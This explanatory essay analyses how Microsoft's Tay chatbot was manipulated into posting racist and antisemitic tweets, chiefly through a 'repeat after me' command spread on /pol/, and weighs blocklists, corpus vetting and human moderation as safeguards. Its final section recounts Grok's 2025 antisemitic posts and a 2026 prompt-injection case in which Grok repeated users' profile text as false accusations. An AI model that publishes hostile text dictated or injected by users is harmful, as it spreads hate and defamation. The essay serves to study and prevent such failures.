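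Outsiders could also see one safeguard at work. When users mentioned Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold, Tay gave safe answers its makers had written in advance. In *Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design*, Sinders (2016) noted that Microsoft had not done the same for Gamergate, rape or domestic violence, though the stock replies about Gamergate seem to have come later in the day. Sinders, who tested and designed chatbot software, thought anyone releasing a bot on Twitter should have expected those subjects to come up, given the site's history of harassment, especially of women.

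Prepared answers depend on what the user mentions, whereas a botmaker's blocklist checks what the bot is about to post. Tay posted the N-word, which any serious list of slurs would include, so either Microsoft had no such check on Tay's output or the "repeat after me" command bypassed it.

### Where the offensive text came from

Which safeguards would have mattered depends on how Tay came to write the tweets, and outsiders disagreed about that. The Verge thought many of the nastiest were copies of what users had told Tay to repeat. Business Insider, in a report that the AI Incident Database reprints, attributed "some — but not all" of the offensive comments, apparently including the call for genocide, to repetition.

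Russell Thomas made the most detailed case that the "repeat after me" command was to blame on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). In the saved threads from /pol/, which began at 11:00, he saw no sign that the early, haphazard baiting had corrupted the bot. At about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on the command, and at 16:55 somebody posted instructions on /pol/. Thomas doesn't give a time zone. If he was using Pacific time, his 11:00 matches the 2 p.m. Eastern that Know Your Meme gives for the first post, and /pol/ had the command for a little over four hours before Tay signed off.

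Thomas first wrote that Tay had absorbed the repeated text and reused it in later conversations, but he corrected himself after searching further and finding no evidence of this. Tay seemed to repeat the words once, straight after the command, and users spread the result through retweets and screenshots. If so, the command let people publish abuse from Microsoft's account without teaching Tay anything. But Thomas was working largely from screenshots and cached pages while Microsoft deleted tweets, so he could have missed cases of reuse. He also acknowledged that he had no access to Tay's code, test results or procedures and might be wrong.

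Thomas suspected that the command was left over from early development, when only engineers talked to Tay and needed a quick way to feed it a sentence. If so, ordinary software testing should have led to its removal before launch. He considered this lapse the root cause, and thought Microsoft was wrong to present the problem as a failure to foresee an attack. His explanation is plausible, but he inferred it mainly from the command's blunt wording. A developer could also have intended the command as another game for users.

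Others thought Tay had learned its racism from users. Dennis Mortensen, the head of a startup that made an automated scheduling assistant, believed Tay probably drew on a "living corpus" to which Microsoft continually added new data, including users' exact conversations with the bot. His view appears in an article that is also in the AI Incident Database, and he too was judging from outside. Another report in the database describes Tay tweeting "feminism is cancer" in reply to someone who had posted the same message. Tay copied the message in some way, but the reply doesn't show whether it stored the phrase for use with other people.

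A bot can pick up racism this quickly. Thomas quotes a developer whose chatbot "went casually racist" a day or two after its release. The developer used the logs to trace the racism to one particularly abusive user, but months later the bot still occasionally made racist remarks.

The machine learning blogger Smerity blamed Tay's training data instead. In *TayAndYou - toxic before human contact*, Smerity showed that one apparently witty reply duplicated a response someone had posted a month earlier, and wrote that most of the tweets that drew attention were probably near-copies of old text. This would be a case of overfitting, in which a model memorises parts of its training data instead of learning general patterns. Smerity thought Tay might not have learned from its users at all. One duplicated joke is slim evidence for such a broad claim, and the claim conflicts with Microsoft's description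 of the data as filtered.

The Gervais tweet fits the corpus explanation best. Thomas found that no "repeat after me" came before it. He thought it was a typical machine-generated sentence that linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism but applied them to the wrong person. He suggested that if the user had asked whether Gervais was a Christian, Tay might have answered that Gervais learned religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity.

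The origin of Tay's best-known Holocaust denial is harder to establish. JTA's *Microsoft pulls tweeting robot after it expresses admiration for Hitler* (2016) reported that when a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied "It was made up" with a clapping-hands emoji. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) attributes the answer to word association, explaining that Tay could identify "the Holocaust" as a noun and find words that went with it, but had no understanding of the event. Those associations could have come from the training data, users that day, or both.

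The command probably accounts for many of the crudest tweets, and the corpus for at least some of the stranger ones. Whether Tay also learned from users within those 16 hours remains unproven.

### What each safeguard would have caught

The botmakers' precautions would have worked very differently on these kinds of tweet:

| Safeguard | Slurs repeated on command | Hateful text repeated without slurs | Unprompted replies, as on the Holocaust or Gervais |
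|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist on all output | Stops known spellings | Misses it | Misses them |
| Vetting the corpus, including users' messages | No effect | No effect on commands; may reduce later reuse | Helps if the corpus was the source |
| Reading samples before launch | Helps if testers try the command | Helps if testers try the command | Finds common faults, misses rare ones |
| Removing the repeat command | Stops it | Stops most of it | No effect |
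| Having people read each tweet before it goes out | Stops it | Stops most of it | Stops most of them, if readers also see the question |

Opt-in replies would have done little in these cases, because someone who wanted to make Tay say something vile could follow it first. A screenshot of the reply could then reach anyone.

The case for a blocklist is still strong. Smerity admitted that Tay would still have found ways to be insulting, but was "certain" that a filter would have flagged most of the worst cases. Garvan, another bot's maker, had already tried something similar. NDTV's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay* describes how a handful of people flooded that bot, in the game Bot or Not?, with racist messages. Garvan at least partly fixed the problem by removing the slurs and making the game gently mock people who tried to put them back.

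Other racist tweets contained nothing a normal blocklist would catch. In one, Tay said that Hitler would have done a better job than "the monkey we have now". Readers can recognize the racism only if they know that Barack Obama was president and that racists have long compared Black people to monkeys. Business Insider reported that Tay also agreed with the "Fourteen Words", a white-supremacist slogan.

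Microsoft could have added names like "Hitler" to the list, which would have caught the Gervais tweet. But "It was made up" is harmless in most conversations. To block it, a filter would have had to check the user's question too, and a filter that refused every question about the Holocaust would also have refused a student who wanted to learn about it. Zo later handled questions about religion in much the same way.

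In Popular Science's *Here's How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot*, Alex Champandard, who had defended makers of creative bots, said that "no finite keyword banlist" would help. He said a bot could be limited to approved replies, but that this would remove the randomness that makes bots interesting. A banlist could not have solved the whole problem, as he said, but it would have helped, because many of Tay's tweets contained slurs that made them instantly recognisable as racist. He also pointed out that attacks need to succeed only rarely. At an offensive rate of 0.05 per cent, a figure he mentioned in passing, Tay would still have posted 48 offensive tweets.

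### Could people have read the tweets?

Smerity thought that 96,000 tweets in a day allowed "little to no quality oversight". That was true of the way Microsoft ran Tay, but the company could have provided more oversight. Over 16 hours, 96,000 tweets is 6,000 an hour. At five seconds per tweet, one person can read 720 an hour, so eight or nine people working at once could have read them all. The reading would have taken about 133 hours in total, or roughly 17 eight-hour shifts.

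Five seconds a tweet is an assumption. It would be enough to spot a slur but not always to judge a reply, since a reply like "It was made up" looks harmless until the reader checks what Tay was answering. At 15 seconds a tweet, Microsoft would have needed 25 people at a time, plus spare staff for busy periods because Tay didn't post at a steady rate. Nobody can read like this for hours without lapses. Even so, Microsoft could have afforded that many people for a day, whereas a hobbyist like Dubbin had to keep his bot small.

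Azeem Azhar, whom Fortune described as an artificial intelligence expert, said Microsoft could have created a blocklist, narrowed the range of replies, or "simply manually moderated Tay for the first few days", even if it answered more slowly. Reading every tweet before it went out for a few days would have covered Tay's whole public life and shown Microsoft what users were trying to do while there was still time to remove the command.

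### The limits of any safeguard

Allison Parrish argued that no program can always produce harmless language, which is why a few days spent on safeguards would not have been enough for Microsoft. At the Autostraddle roundtable, she said the problem with Tay was how and where people encountered the bad words in its output, not their mere presence. The meaning of a sentence depends partly on who is speaking and to whom. A corpus leaves out most of that information, as does a filter that reads one tweet at a time. Thricedotted added that researchers had hardly worked out how machines could infer what a sentence means, let alone what someone is doing by saying it.

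Kazemi drew on Mark Sample's distinction between "closed" and "open" bots. @everyword was closed because it could post only the words on its list, and Parrish could in principle have checked every one. An open bot takes in outside material, so its maker can never see everything it might say. Tay was about as open as a bot could be. Parrish's call for constant attention is an argument for more safeguards and more staff, and doesn't suggest that precautions were pointless.

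Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, had a different objection. In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky*, he named the "obvious fixes": a list of banned terms, a human moderator, and rules to stop Tay from learning from a single user or using newly learned material in public. He argued that these would make Tay appear smarter without addressing the real problem, which was that "Tay simply had no idea what it was saying".

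Hammond thought Microsoft needed a machine that could tell when a user was trying to trick it. It didn't have to wait for one that understood everything, which he called a risky 20-year research project. Hammond had performed improvised comedy for about 20 years, and he compared Tay's situation to having a drunken audience member shout obscene suggestions. A good performer recognises what is happening and either turns the suggestion into something harmless or moves on. He thought Tay could have told users that it knew they were playing with it, and named the source of any newly learned "fact" it repeated in public. He guessed that embarrassment would have discouraged even the nastiest attackers.

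Garvan's experience with his game offers some support for teasing people who misbehave, though users of /pol/ might have enjoyed being called out. Naming the source, much as Kazemi had suggested, would have worked better on tweets that users dictated. Neither idea would have prevented the Gervais tweet, which answered a simple question. Hammond was right that a blocklist doesn't make a bot any less ignorant, but Microsoft had good reason to block slurs before anyone solved that problem, because slurs hurt the people who see them whether or not the bot understands them.

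### Grok in 2025 and 2026

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is far more capable than Tay. It runs on a large language model and answers people publicly on X, formerly Twitter. Yet on 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". In a post quoted by PolitiFact, it spoke approvingly of "camps and worse" and called the approach "effective because it's total", wording that a filter based on a list of slurs would not have blocked.

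xAI blamed an update to the software around the model. In its apology, which KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes, it said that outdated code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. The update was live for 16 hours, as long as Tay was. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said the change had added old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts.

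Users' posts supplied extremist material, and xAI's instructions made Grok too likely to follow it. xAI said the fault was "independent of the underlying language model", which suggests that Grok picked up the views from posts it read while composing replies rather than from training. Musk put more emphasis on users, saying Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". Hammond saw a similar weakness in Tay, which was much worse at language.

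Reading samples before Grok's original launch could not have revealed a fault that xAI introduced later. The company would have had to test Grok again after each update, using hostile posts as input. On the evening of 8 July, Grok's account said that xAI had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Botmakers apply their blocklists at the same point. PolitiFact asked the company what steps it was taking and got no response. xAI later said it had removed the old code and restructured the system.

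In August 2026 users found a way to misuse Grok that was much closer to "repeat after me". They got it to accuse Musk falsely of viewing child sexual abuse material and to call for his assassination, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). The chatbot was repeating inflammatory text from users' profiles. Grok's own explanation was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system reads as part of its task. A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but as with Tay, a company's bot published words that strangers had written. Neither statement needed a slur, so a blocklist like Kazemi's would have been little use. xAI needed a rule against reposting users' text as Grok's own, a risk mewo2 had warned botmakers about.
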